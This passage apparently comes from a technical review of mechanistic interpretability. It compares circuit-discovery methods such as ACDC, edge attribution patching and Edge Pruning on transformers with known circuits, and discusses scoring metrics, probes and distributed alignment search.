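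They tried the part of this test that concerns replacement values on small image networks, using software that proves properties of neural networks. Circuits found with zero or mean ablation passed in 33% to 63% of cases, depending on the dataset and the ablation. Circuits found with the proof software always passed and were about the same size. However, finding one for the CIFAR-10 image dataset took about 90 minutes on average, compared with a fraction of a second with ablation.

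This is a stricter version of resample ablation because real inputs produce the replacement values. For the proportion model on inputs of equal length, it would leave out the position edge, so it doesn't settle whether reading positions is part of the task.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that fit a network trained to compute XOR, which had two hidden layers of three neurons. They tested every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 gave the right answer every time. On average, 535.8 assignments of logic gates to neurons were consistent with each circuit's activations. Starting instead from two candidate algorithms, they searched the network for places that matched them and found 159 matches with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each algorithm. As the hidden layers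 grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

These counts overstate how much the explanations disagree. A circuit only had to give the right output, so a working circuit with a useless neuron added counted as a second circuit. The networks also had far more capacity than one logic gate needs, and the counts fell when Méloux's team trained one network on several gates at once. But the team argues that choosing the smallest circuit wouldn't settle which explanation is correct, since one extra node is a weak reason to reject a completely different explanation.

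Many subgraphs may reproduce a compiled model's output, but researchers don't have to infer the correct one from tests because the compiler records which components the program uses. A discovery method is given only the tests, so it can lose points for returning a circuit that passes all of them but differs from the compiler's record.

Conmy's team built a case like this, a tiny transformer in which an MLP computes the logical OR of two heads' outputs. On the only input the team used, both heads output 1, so removing either head's edge changes nothing as long as the other remains. ACDC therefore dropped the first edge it tried and kept the second, although the answer key contains both. The key is right, but the set of inputs is too narrow. Inputs on which only one head outputs 1 would have shown that both edges matter.

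In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found similar ambiguity in trained language models. They ran ACDC repeatedly on five Pythia models that had to copy a token from earlier in the text, using common words in some runs and rare ones in others. The 75 resulting circuits differed, even between runs on the same kind of words, but circuits found on one kind of word also worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, the edges that most conditions shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

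When small transformers were trained to follow two separate rules, the tests distinguished the two mechanisms, which showed that the tests could detect a real difference. So in models like Pythia, low overlap with one published circuit is weak evidence that a method has found the wrong mechanism.

### Scoring a list of edges

Once there is an answer key, the simplest scores compare two lists. Precision is the share of returned edges that are in the ground-truth circuit, and recall is the share of the ground-truth circuit that the method returned. Both depend on how many edges the method returns. Most methods can return more or fewer, so researchers often score the whole ranking with edge AUROC instead. If T is the set of true edges, F is the set of all other edges and s is the method's score for an edge, then, leaving out ties,

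$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|T|\,|F|}\sum_{t \in T}\sum_{f \in F} \mathbb{1}\big[s(t) > s(f)\big]$$

It is also the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of true edges included against the share of false edges included as the circuit grows.

Suppose a model has 110 possible edges, of which 11 are in the circuit, and a method ranks 10 false edges above every true one. Each true edge still ranks above 89 of the 99 false edges, so the AUROC is 89/99, or 0.90. But an 11-edge circuit built from the top of this ranking contains one true edge. A second method might put 10 true edges first and the last true edge at the very bottom. Its AUROC is almost the same:

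| | 10 false edges first | 10 true edges first |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| true edges in the top 11 | 1 | 10 |
| precision and recall of the top 11 | 9% | 91% |
| average precision | 0.35 | 0.92 |

Average precision is the mean of the precision at each rank where a true edge appears. It distinguishes the two methods because it depends heavily on the top of the ranking. AUROC gives equal weight to ranking a true edge above any false edge, and most false edges are easy to rank low when the circuit is small.

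These sizes are realistic. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* lists many semi-synthetic models with 110 possible edges and circuits of about 11. Its method, a network trained to predict circuits, had a median AUROC of 0.946 on 16 test models. With its answer limited to no more edges than the true circuit has, its median precision was 0.534 and its median recall 0.462. Even this test is easier than studying an ordinary model, where researchers don't know how large the true circuit is.

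AUROC also depends on how researchers draw the curve. An algorithm such as ACDC produces only a few circuits, one for each threshold, so the curve has gaps. Conmy's team filled them pessimistically, giving no credit for true edges until the next circuit that includes them. Under this rule, a method that found 3 of the 15 reversal edges, made no mistakes and never found the other 12 would score 0.200, the same as ACDC with resample ablation. With straight lines between the points, it would score 0.6. A method can therefore score below 0.5 without ranking edges worse than chance. ACDC probably scored this low because it never found the edges that carry only constant information.

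A related problem arose in the graph-learning paper. Each curve in its main results uses circuits of ten fixed sizes. When the curves used every available threshold instead, ACDC's median rose from slightly below that of the paper's own method to the highest of all the methods.

### Scoring by behaviour

Other scores need no answer key, because they measure faithfulness. For the indirect-object task, this is usually the share of the full model's logit difference (the gap between the right and wrong names) that the circuit recovers:

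$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{logit difference of the circuit}}{\text{logit difference of the full model}}$$

The average of this score over prompts depends on whether we average or divide first. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 on both. Dividing the average differences gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Dividing first and then averaging gives the mean of 50% and 200%, or 125%. Miller's team found that dividing first also gave substantially higher scores for the indirect-object circuit. Scores varied widely between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. An average near 100% can therefore hide prompts on which the circuit does far too little or far too much.

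Two summary scores measure faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against the share of edges kept, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and the horizontal line at 1, and lower is better. They can rank circuits differently only when a circuit scores above the full model, which improves its CPR but worsens its CMD.

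In the graph-learning paper's results, CPR and CMD add up to 0.999 for all eight methods and variants. This equals the width of the range of circuit sizes, which runs from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, so the circuits almost never scored above the full model and either score can be calculated from the other. Circuits with more than 10% of the edges make up 90% of that range, while the median true circuit in those tests has 5.7% of the edges. Both scores therefore mostly measure circuits much larger than the correct one.

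Methods can rank differently depending on whether they are scored on preserving the model's behaviour or on matching the known circuit. The network trained to predict circuits had a higher average precision against the known circuit than the version of SP that scores components (0.489 against 0.352), but a lower CPR, which measures behaviour (0.820 against 0.861). SP is trained to preserve the model's output, and a subgraph can do that without containing the known circuit's edges.

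Behaviour scores also depend on whether the experiment tests the circuit the method returned. Researchers often keep all outgoing edges of any component that has at least one outgoing edge in the circuit, which adds many edges the method rejected. Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

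## How circuit-discovery methods perform on known circuits

Researchers have scored more than a dozen circuit-discovery methods on models with known circuits. With nearly all of these methods, a researcher pairs each input with a corrupted input, runs the model on both, and tries to determine how much the output would change if a given edge carried its value from the corrupted run. The methods differ in how they determine this for hundreds or thousands of edges.

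A simplified version of the OR transformer shows how the methods differ. Two heads output the numbers a and b, and an MLP computes min(a + b, 1), so it outputs 1 if either head does. Both heads output 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted input. The true circuit contains both edges from the heads into the MLP, but ACDC dropped one of them on the original OR transformer.

### Removing edges one at a time

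ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) starts with the model's full graph G and prunes a working copy, H. It goes through the components from the output back to the input. At each component it takes the incoming edges in turn and swaps the value on the edge for the corrupted one. If H_new is the copy without that edge, ACDC deletes the edge permanently when

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

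The KL divergence D measures how far the pruned model's predicted probability distribution is from the full model's, and is 0 when the two are the same. For compiled models, Conmy and colleagues instead used the L2 distance between the outputs. The researcher chooses the threshold τ, and a larger τ usually gives a smaller circuit. Running ACDC at many thresholds gives the points of a ROC curve.

Each test compares the new copy with the current one, so small losses can add up. A hundred deletions that each move the output by just under τ can move it by almost 100τ in total. Working backwards helps because once a component has lost all its outgoing edges, its incoming edges can't affect the output, so ACDC deletes them too.

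In the example, deleting a's edge leaves min(0 + 1, 1) = 1, so the output doesn't change and ACDC removes the edge. Deleting b's edge as well would give 0, so ACDC keeps it. If ACDC had tried b first, it would have kept a's edge instead. Conmy's team tested incoming edges in order from later layers to earlier ones, and found one case among their tasks in which the order affected the result.

ACDC needs a separate run for every edge it tests. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges at the level of detail Conmy's team used, and CodeLlama-13B, a language model for code, has 3.88 million.

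### Learning which parts to keep

Subnetwork Probing (SP) tests all components at once. It gives each one a mask z between 0 and 1 and replaces its output with z times the clean value plus (1 − z) times the corrupted value. Gradient descent adjusts the masks while the model's weights stay frozen. The loss has one term for the change in the model's output and another, multiplied by a constant λ, for the number of components kept. At the end, SP rounds every mask to 0 or 1.

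Subnetwork probing (SP) was developed to find a subnetwork whose internal vectors still let a simple classifier read off linguistic information. Conmy's team removed the classifier, trained on the KL divergence instead, and mixed in corrupted values where the original used zeros. Node-level SP cannot distinguish the edges between two components it keeps, so edge-level SP gives every edge its own mask.

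Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, developed the idea further. In Edge Pruning, component i computes

$$y_i = f_i\Big(\sum_{j<i} \big(z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j\big)\Big)$$

where f is the component's own computation, y and ỹ are the clean and corrupted outputs of earlier components, and z with the subscript ji is the mask on the edge from j to i. Each component may now read a different mixture, so the model can no longer keep a single running sum in the residual stream. Edge Pruning stores every earlier output separately and adds them up afresh for each reader, which takes more memory.

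Training has to push the masks towards 0 or 1, or the final rounding would change the circuit. Bhaskar's team draws each mask from a random distribution between −0.1 and 1.1 and clips it to between 0 and 1, so many masks are exactly 0 or 1. A penalty pulls the share of removed edges towards a target that rises during training. The team also found that it was hard to remove enough edges with edge masks alone, so they added a mask for each component that can switch off all its outgoing edges together.

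A size penalty also causes a problem in the OR example. One edge is enough to keep the output at 1, so the penalty favors a mask that keeps one edge and drops the other, as ACDC does.

### Estimating effects from gradients

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces the experiments with an estimate. Corrupting the edge from u to v changes the input of v by the difference between u's corrupted and clean outputs. If the change is small, its effect on the output is roughly that difference times the slope of the output with respect to v's input:

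$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(u \to v) = (a_u - a'_u)^\top \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v}\right|_{x}$$

Here m is the performance measure, such as the logit difference, and the a's with subscript u are the clean and corrupted outputs of u. The slope is computed on the clean input x. One backward pass gives the slopes for every component, so the number of runs EAP needs to score all the edges doesn't depend on how many edges there are.

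The estimate goes wrong when the slope at the clean input doesn't represent the whole change. In the OR example, a + b is 2, where min(a + b, 1) is flat, so both edges score 0. Compiled models contain more extreme cases. In Tracr's sorting model, the head that moves the numbers into place gives the matching token an attention score of 100 and the beginning-of-sequence token 50. The matching token's attention weight is therefore within 2 × 10⁻²² of 1, and its slope is also about 2 × 10⁻²². EAP scores the edges into that head's queries and keys at almost 0, although corrupting them would put the numbers in the wrong order.

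EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the slope over several points between the corrupted and the clean input. With x and x′ now standing for the two inputs' embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, the version called EAP-IG-inputs is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(u \to v) = (a_u - a'_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{Z+1}\sum_{z=0}^{Z} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v}\right|_{x' + \frac{z}{Z}(x - x')}$$

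EAP-IG-activations interpolates a component's activations instead of the embeddings, so it must repeat the process for every layer. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark discussed below, uses Z = 5. Its formula divides a sum of Z + 1 terms by Z, but this constant doesn't affect the ranking of edges.

If the two heads' outputs in the OR example grow in proportion to the embeddings, a + b is 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2 at the six points. The slope is 1 at the first three points and 0 at the others, so the average slope is 0.5 and each edge scores 0.5.

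| method | a's edge | b's edge | edges found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, trying a first | deleted | kept | 1 of 2 |
| learned masks with a size penalty | one kept, one dropped | | 1 of 2 |
| EAP | 0 | 0 | 0 of 2 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 of 2 |

EAP-IG-inputs does better here because it moves both heads together. But sampling a few points along the path is not always enough. In a compiled head, attention jumps from one token to another within a narrow part of the path, and the sampled points can all fall outside it.

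### Early results on two compiled models

In 2023, Conmy's team made the first comparison, scoring ACDC, SP and HISP on the compiled `frac_prevs` and list-reversal models. Miller and colleagues later found that all three methods recover both circuits perfectly when the correct circuit is defined to match the ablation used, so the original comparison is now mainly of historical interest.

In 2024, Bhaskar's team reported that Edge Pruning also recovered both circuits perfectly. This confirms that the method works, but it can't show that it is better than the others, since older, cruder methods had reached the same score. The two circuits are short, and their graphs contain few components that do nothing. Researchers needed more and harder models to rank the methods.

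### Sixteen semi-synthetic models

Gupta and colleagues ran five methods on the 16 main models of INTERPBENCH. For EAP-IG they used ten interpolation points. The methods treat a head's query, key and value inputs as separate targets, but SIIT training only fixes what the whole head does, so the team counted a head's edge as found if a method returned it for any of the three. They scored each method on each model by edge AUROC and compared ACDC with the others:

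| ACDC against | p-value | effect size |
|---|---|---|
| node-level SP | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| edge-level SP | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 |

The effect size is the probability that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score of the other method, with ties counting half. By convention, anything above 0.71 is large. ACDC clearly beat node-level SP, although the 2023 comparison had found no clear difference between them. Plain EAP did worst.

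Gupta's team calls the test a Mann–Whitney U-test, which treats the two sets of scores as independent samples, but the reported effect sizes and p-values don't fit that test. With 16 scores on each side, a U-test would give the smaller p-value to the comparison with the larger effect, yet the comparison with edge-level SP has the smaller effect (0.541) and the smaller p-value. The p-values look like those of a paired test, which compares two methods model by model. If so, ACDC's lead over edge-level SP is small but fairly consistent across models.

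EAP also looks worse when the methods are compared model by model. The p-value for edge-level SP against EAP is 0.000031, the lowest a paired rank test can give with 16 models, so edge-level SP must have scored higher on every model.

The p-value of 0.099 doesn't show that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, although the team concludes that it does. The test covered 16 models, and about half of them seem to have a single-component circuit, on which most methods should do well, so it could easily have missed a real but modest gap.

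To explain the weak results of EAP and SP, Gupta's team looked at the models' gradients and found that they were very small. They suggest that training to 100% interchange intervention accuracy, and to 100% on its strict version, may have caused this. This is plausible because they used the cross-entropy loss with EAP for classification tasks, and the slope of that loss with respect to the right answer's logit is the probability of the right answer minus 1. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.999999, the slope is one millionth in magnitude.

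Small gradients can distort EAP's ranking of edges because the gradients shrink by different amounts on different inputs. Dividing every edge's score by the same number would leave the order unchanged. In an average of EAP scores over a dataset, the few inputs on which the model is least certain dominate, and they may not use the whole circuit. SP could remove components that matter because its size penalty stays the same while the gradients shrink. EAP-IG also takes gradients at inputs halfway between clean and corrupted, where the model is probably less certain, which would explain why it did well on the same models.

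ACDC was not the best method on every task. On case 33, which checks whether each token has an odd or even number of letters, every method except EAP beat it, and Gupta's team left the reason open. The semi-synthetic models were also harder than the compiled ones. For all but five tasks, ACDC's edge AUROC was at least as high on the compiled model as on the semi-synthetic one.

### A known circuit in a larger benchmark

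MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, mostly tests methods on ordinary language models, where it can only score how well a circuit preserves behaviour. For circuit discovery it adds one model with a known circuit, which Mueller's team trained, following INTERPBENCH, to identify indirect objects. Their edge AUROC scores on this model are:

| method | replacement values | edge AUROC |
|---|---|---|
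| EAP-IG-activations | corrupted input | 0.81 |
| EAP | mean | 0.78 |
| EAP | learned constant | 0.77 |
| uniform gradient sampling | corrupted input | 0.74 |
| EAP | corrupted input | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | corrupted input | 0.71 |
| information flow routes | none | 0.71 |
| node-level EAP-IG | corrupted input | 0.62 |
| random ranking | | 0.44 |
| node-level EAP | corrupted input | 0.30 |
| exact edge patching | corrupted input | 0.28 |

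Uniform gradient sampling is another mask method. For each edge, it learns a probability θ that the edge belongs to the circuit. On each run it usually sets the mask to 0 or 1, but with probability θ(1 − θ) it picks a random value in between. That happens 25% of the time when θ is 0.5 and about 5% of the time when θ is 0.95, so the method mostly explores edges whose θ is near 0.5. The information flow routes method does not intervene on the model. It keeps an edge if the source's output closely resembles the target's input.

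Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG-inputs generally performs best. This holds for the behaviour scores on language models, but on the only model with a known circuit, EAP-IG-inputs scored lower than all three versions of plain EAP. The differences among the better methods are also hard to trust, because a random ranking, which should score about 0.5, scored 0.44 on this model. Chance can apparently change a score there by several hundredths.

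The strangest result is the 0.28 for exact edge patching, which corrupts one edge at a time and measures the real effect. EAP, which approximates the same quantity, scored 0.73. Mueller's team notes that it ran exact patching on fewer examples because the method is slow, and that measuring each edge separately may not predict what happens when many edges are corrupted at once. The second explanation would apply equally to EAP. A score of 0.28 means that a true edge usually ranked below a false one, and reversing the ranking would give 0.72. The measurements may contain information about the circuit that the ranking doesn't reflect properly, for instance because it places edges with large negative effects at the bottom.

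ACDC is not among MIB's baselines, so the winner of the INTERPBENCH comparison has no score on this model.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition built on MIB, in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*) combined the edge scores of several methods, for example by averaging them, and also used EAP-IG scores to initialize Edge Pruning's masks. Another team recalculated EAP-IG scores on random resamples of the data and discarded edges whose score changed sign. A third scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges.

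The entries matched or beat MIB's baselines on many of the language-model tasks they attempted, but the results table reports no scores for any of them on the model with the known circuit. Some of their ideas address weaknesses that tests on known circuits had revealed, such as unstable gradient estimates. Testing whether these ideas find more of the correct edges would have taken little effort.

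### A network trained on known circuits

The methods described so far all analyse each model separately, without using the circuits of other models. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) introduces Graph Circuit Learning (GCL), which trains a graph neural network on semi-synthetic models with known circuits and then applies it to new models. A graph neural network computes a representation for each node of a graph and repeatedly updates it using the representations of neighbouring nodes.

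GCL first runs the transformer on clean and corrupted inputs and does one backward pass. For each edge it collects six vectors: the source component's output in each run, the part of each output that reaches the target, the gradient at the target, and that gradient translated back to the source. The edge's EAP score is the change in what reaches the target multiplied by the gradient there, so the network's inputs are enough to reproduce EAP.

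It then turns every edge of the transformer's graph into a node and connects two nodes when information can flow from one to the other. After several rounds of updates, it pools the results over token positions and inputs and gives each edge a score. Training compares these scores with the true circuit and gives extra weight to circuit edges because they are rare.

The paper uses a graph because the effects of edges don't simply add up. It measures the interaction between two edges by corrupting both at once and subtracting the effects of corrupting each one alone. In the OR example, corrupting either edge alone changes nothing and corrupting both lowers the output by 1, so the interaction is −1. The paper proves that for small changes to two edges entering the same component, the interaction depends mainly on the curvature of the output, which EAP's straight-line estimate leaves out.

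The researchers trained on 25 models, but these fall into only 7 groups of related circuits because so many INTERPBENCH models duplicate one another. The 16 test models come from 16 other groups, and some are much larger, with up to 1,520 edges compared with at most 262 in the training models. Cross-validation on the training models selected one of 46 versions of the network, which reached a median edge AUROC of 0.946 on the test models. The test medians for all 46 versions ranged from 0.816 to 0.962, so the choice of version matters about as much as the choice between good methods.

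One test of whether the graph helps removed its connections, so that the network had to judge each edge on its own. The median fell only to 0.926. Performance dropped more near the top of the ranking. When the returned circuit could be no larger than the true one, median precision fell from 0.534 to 0.381.

The researchers also adapted PGExplainer, a method for explaining graph neural networks. It trains a small network on one transformer at a time to propose masks that preserve the transformer's output, so it can be trained without a known circuit, although the researchers used known circuits to choose its settings. Its median was 0.950, practically the same as GCL's.

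GCL can also learn regularities of the benchmark, such as how often an MLP belongs to a circuit, that may not hold for other transformers. The paper restricts its conclusions to semi-synthetic models. It also describes other 2026 methods that learn to find circuits without this kind of training data. For example, MechRL rewards a search policy for the results of its interventions, and Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment translates importance scores from one model to another.

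### How the curve changes the ranking

The AUROC scores of 0.946 and 0.950 come from curves that join only ten points with straight lines, one point for each fixed circuit size. In a model with 110 edges, the three smallest sizes allow no edges, and the others allow 1, 2, 5, 11, 22, 55 and 110.

Joining so few points can lower a good method's score and raise a worse one's. Suppose 11 of the 110 edges are in the circuit. One method ranks 7 true edges first, then 4 false ones, then the remaining 4 true ones. Another ranks 10 true edges first and puts the remaining one at the bottom.

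| | 7 true, 4 false, 4 true | 10 true, last one at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC from every threshold | 0.985 | 0.909 |
| AUROC from the ten sizes | 0.969 | 0.932 |

The ten-point curve has no points between 11 and 22 edges, so it doesn't show how quickly the first method finds its last 4 edges. Between 55 and 110 edges, it rises steadily for the second method, although that method finds nothing there until the final edge. As a result, the gap between the two methods shrinks by half.

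The researchers therefore also scored the methods using every available threshold. On the ten-point curves, EAP-IG had the highest median, ahead of PGExplainer and GCL. The table shows the medians with all thresholds, and each method's precision and recall when it could return no more edges than the true circuit has.

| method | median AUROC, all thresholds | median precision | median recall |
|---|---|---|---|
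| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.708 | 0.562 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.600 | 0.586 |
| GCL | 0.945 | 0.534 | 0.462 |
| PGExplainer | 0.887 | 0.500 | 0.487 |
| edge-level SP | 0.855 | 0.500 | 0.473 |
| node-level SP | 0.848 | 0.500 | 0.362 |

The researchers treat the ten-size version as primary because it tests every method on circuits of the same sizes. Using all thresholds also has a flaw, since ACDC and SP have at most 16 points each, from the 16 settings the team tried, while the other methods have one for every distinct score. GCL's 0.945 also comes from a different version of the network, because cross-validation chose a different one under this scoring. Even so, the top three methods in the table all measure or estimate the effect of each edge directly, and they also have the best precision and recall.

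Gupta's team found plain EAP worse than edge-level SP on all 16 of their models, but here its median is well ahead (0.960 against 0.855). The test models overlap only partly, and the GCL study tuned more. For each method, it used the training models to choose whether to rank edges by raw score or absolute size, and whether to take the top edges outright or grow the circuit backwards from the output. The first choice determines whether an edge with a large negative score ranks at the top or the bottom, which could account for much of the difference. EAP is also still less dependable than its median suggests. Its mean AUROC was 0.896, so it must have done badly on a few models.

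Tuning of this kind requires known circuits, so someone studying an ordinary language model would have to guess the right settings or carry them over from models whose circuits are known.

### Finding a circuit of the right size

The methods look weaker on precision and recall than on AUROC. At its measured precision and recall, ACDC would return about 13 edges for a true circuit of 16, and 9 of them would be correct. No method reached a median recall of 60%, even though these transformers are far smaller than GPT-2 small.

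Part of the shortfall may come from the official circuits. An official circuit can include a component whose replacement never changes the output, as in the model that copies its input, and a method that measures effects will leave that component out. This can't explain the shortfall in precision, which depends on the edges a method includes that aren't in the official circuit.

Allowing a larger circuit solves most of the recall problem. When methods could keep 10% of the edges, nearly twice the median true circuit's share, median recall was 1.000 for EAP-IG, 0.978 for ACDC and 0.892 for GCL. Median precision at that size was about 0.3 for all three, so typically about 70% of the edges they returned were wrong. On these models, ACDC and EAP-IG can therefore produce a list that typically contains all or nearly all of the circuit, but a researcher would still have to remove most of the list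 by other means.

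## Whether probes and causal-abstraction tests recover the program's variables

Circuit-discovery methods identify components and connections, but not what those parts compute. For example, the compiled `frac_prevs` model computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". A perfect circuit-discovery result would identify the first MLP and the head in the second attention layer. It would not show that the MLP writes a 1 for each "x" into a variable called `is_x`, or that the head averages `is_x` over the tokens so far. To find such variables, researchers train a probe to read them from the model's internal vectors, or they swap part of a vector and check whether the output changes as a candidate program predicts. `frac_prevs` is small enough that we can work out the correct result for each approach by hand.

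### What a probe reports

A linear probe is a small classifier whose input is one of the network's internal vectors. For a yes-or-no property, it computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where h is the vector, w and b are the probe's own weights, and σ squeezes the result into a probability. The researcher runs the network on many inputs, records h, labels each example by whether the property holds, and adjusts w and b until the predictions stop improving. The network's weights stay fixed. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a translation model and a probe that predicts from the first hidden layer whether the input is English or French. If the layer carried no information about the language, the probe's error would stay high.

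In `frac_prevs`, a probe for `is_x` can reach 100% accuracy before the first MLP has computed the variable. The embedding stores each token as a one-hot vector, so one dimension is already 1 for "x" and 0 for every other token, and the probe can read that dimension. After the MLP, the same information is in two dimensions and the accuracy is still 100%. A plot of accuracy against depth would therefore be flat and would not show where the model computes `is_x`.

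A probe for the token "a" also succeeds at every layer, because a Tracr model never erases its input. The program doesn't use this information, since it only distinguishes "x" from a, b and c. A linear probe can learn any yes-or-no property of the token by giving a high weight to some letters and a low weight to the others. With four letters, 14 properties are true of some letters and false of others, and probes for all 14 score 100%.

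Probes do better on information that comes from other positions. Suppose the letters are independent and a probe has to predict the model's output at the fourth token. Before the second attention layer, the vector at that position contains only the fourth letter and its index. The output is an average to which four letters contribute equally, so the best possible probe explains a quarter of the variance. After the attention head has run, a probe explains all of it. This jump correctly locates the head as the component that brings in the other tokens.

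A probe can also fail on a vector that contains all the information it needs. For example, no linear probe on `frac_prevs` can detect whether a token is "x" or has an even index, but not both, because a linear probe can only add a score for the token to a score for the index. A probe with a hidden layer could learn this property, although the model never computes it.

### Swapping the variable

To learn whether the model uses a piece of information, a researcher has to change it. On the input `x, a, c, x`, the output at the last token is 1/2. An interchange intervention can replace the value of `is_x` at that token with its value from a source input that ends in a different letter, such as `x, a, c, b`. This sets `is_x` to 0, so the head averages 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the output falls to 1/4. The program also returns 1/4 when the same change is made to its `is_x` variable.

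Changing the stored token after the first MLP does not affect the output, because the head reads only the positions, the constant, the beginning-of-sequence marker and `is_x`. For example, replacing the stored "x" with an "a" leaves the output at 1/2. The same replacement before the first MLP does affect the output, because the MLP then computes `is_x` from the altered token.

| change at the last token | where | accuracy of a probe for "x" there | output |
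|---|---|---|---|
| stored token, x to a | before the first MLP | 100% | 1/4 |
| stored token, x to a | after the first MLP | 100% | 1/2 |
| `is_x`, 1 to 0 | after the first MLP | 100% | 1/4 |
| `is_x`, 1 to 0 | after the second attention layer | 100% | 1/2 |

Replacing the "a" in the second position with a "b" at any layer leaves the output unchanged. Unlike the probes, the swaps therefore show that the model uses the token until the first MLP has run, then uses `is_x` until the head has run, and never uses the difference between a and b.

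Swaps cannot distinguish `is_x` from its complement, a variable that is 1 for every token except "x". A program could average this complement and subtract the result from 1. On x, a, c, x the complement is 0, 1, 1, 0. Swapping in a 1 at the last token raises the average to 3/4, so the program returns 1/4, the same result as the matching swap on `is_x`. The two programs agree on every swap, so both have an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. This ambiguity matters little because the two variables carry the same information, but a grader who accepted only the compiler's label would mark one of them wrong.

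A more serious ambiguity arises with the hypothesis that the `is_x` dimension stores the whole token and the head does the check for "x". Swapping in the last token of x, a, c, b gives the hypothesized program a "b", and it returns 1/4. The same swap in the network sets `is_x` to 0, and the network also returns 1/4. The hypothesis passes every possible swap but is false, because the dimension is 0 for a, b and c alike.

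The hypothesis fails the formal definition of causal abstraction, which requires a function that maps the network's value to the variable's value. No function can recover a, b or c from a 0. An IIA that compares only final outputs doesn't test whether such a function exists. A probe on this single dimension would reveal the mistake because it could not separate a from b, so it is worth running both tests even in a model this small.

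### Searching for the right direction

Tracr gives each variable its own dimensions, so a researcher can swap a variable by swapping a few numbers. In trained networks, a variable usually spreads over many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to find such variables, and illustrates the problem with a network that computes the logical AND of two inputs. The network rotates the inputs by 20 degrees, so that its hidden units are

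$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

and it returns true when they add up to more than 1.8. It is right on all four inputs. Now take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and swap the first unit as if it held the first input. The units become 0.60 and 0.94, which add up to 1.54, so the network returns false where the program returns true. Over all 32 swaps, the network and the program disagree on two, which gives an IIA of 93.75%.

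The network follows the program exactly, but it represents the two inputs along directions rotated 20 degrees from the hidden vector's coordinate axes. Rotating the vector back gives two numbers equal to the inputs, and swapping these numbers between runs gives an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%.

DAS learns the rotation. For each pair of inputs, it multiplies the hidden vector by an orthogonal matrix, replaces a chosen number of the rotated coordinates with their values from the source, and rotates the result back. The network then finishes its computation, and gradient descent adjusts the matrix to bring the output closer to the program's. The loss is the one used in interchange intervention training, but here the network stays frozen and only the alignment changes. When the variable takes up a single direction v of length 1, the swap is

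$$h' = h_b + \big(v \cdot h_s - v \cdot h_b\big)\,v$$

where h_b and h_s are the base and source vectors.

The same paper tested DAS on a small network trained to decide whether two pairs of objects both match or both don't, written (w = x) = (y = z). DAS found subspaces for both "w = x" and "y = z" with an IIA of 100%. It also reached 100% IIA on a language model trained to judge whether one sentence entails another that differs in a single word. The candidate variable was whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal".

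Further analysis showed that the subspace for entailment splits into two parts, each of which stores the identity of one word. Swapping both words has the same effect as swapping the relation between them, so DAS gave a perfect score to a variable that the network had not computed at that point. This is the same confusion as the one between `is_x` and the token, but in a trained model. The subspaces for equality did not split, so the result for that network supports the proposed program more strongly.

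### Directions that pass without being used

DAS searches for a direction along which swapping activations gives the right output, but the network may not normally use that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this happens in a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units hold x, 0 and x, and the network outputs x by adding twice the second unit to the third.

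The first unit varies with the input, but nothing reads it, so it is disconnected. The second unit would affect the output, but it is always 0, so it is dormant. Only the third unit carries the input to the output. Swapping along the direction halfway between the first two units can still change the output as if we had swapped the third. With a base of 3 and a source of 5, this swap changes the hidden vector from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3). The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it becomes 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, the same as if we had swapped the third unit. This happens because the swap moves the difference between the two inputs from the disconnected unit into the dormant one.

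The compiled `frac_prevs` model has a similar pair after its first MLP. The dimension that stores the token "x" varies with the input, but no later layer reads it. The `frac_prevs` dimension is still 0 everywhere, but the model's output will come from it. Combine them into one direction:

$$v = 0.966\,(\text{stored x}) + 0.259\,(\texttt{frac\_prevs})$$

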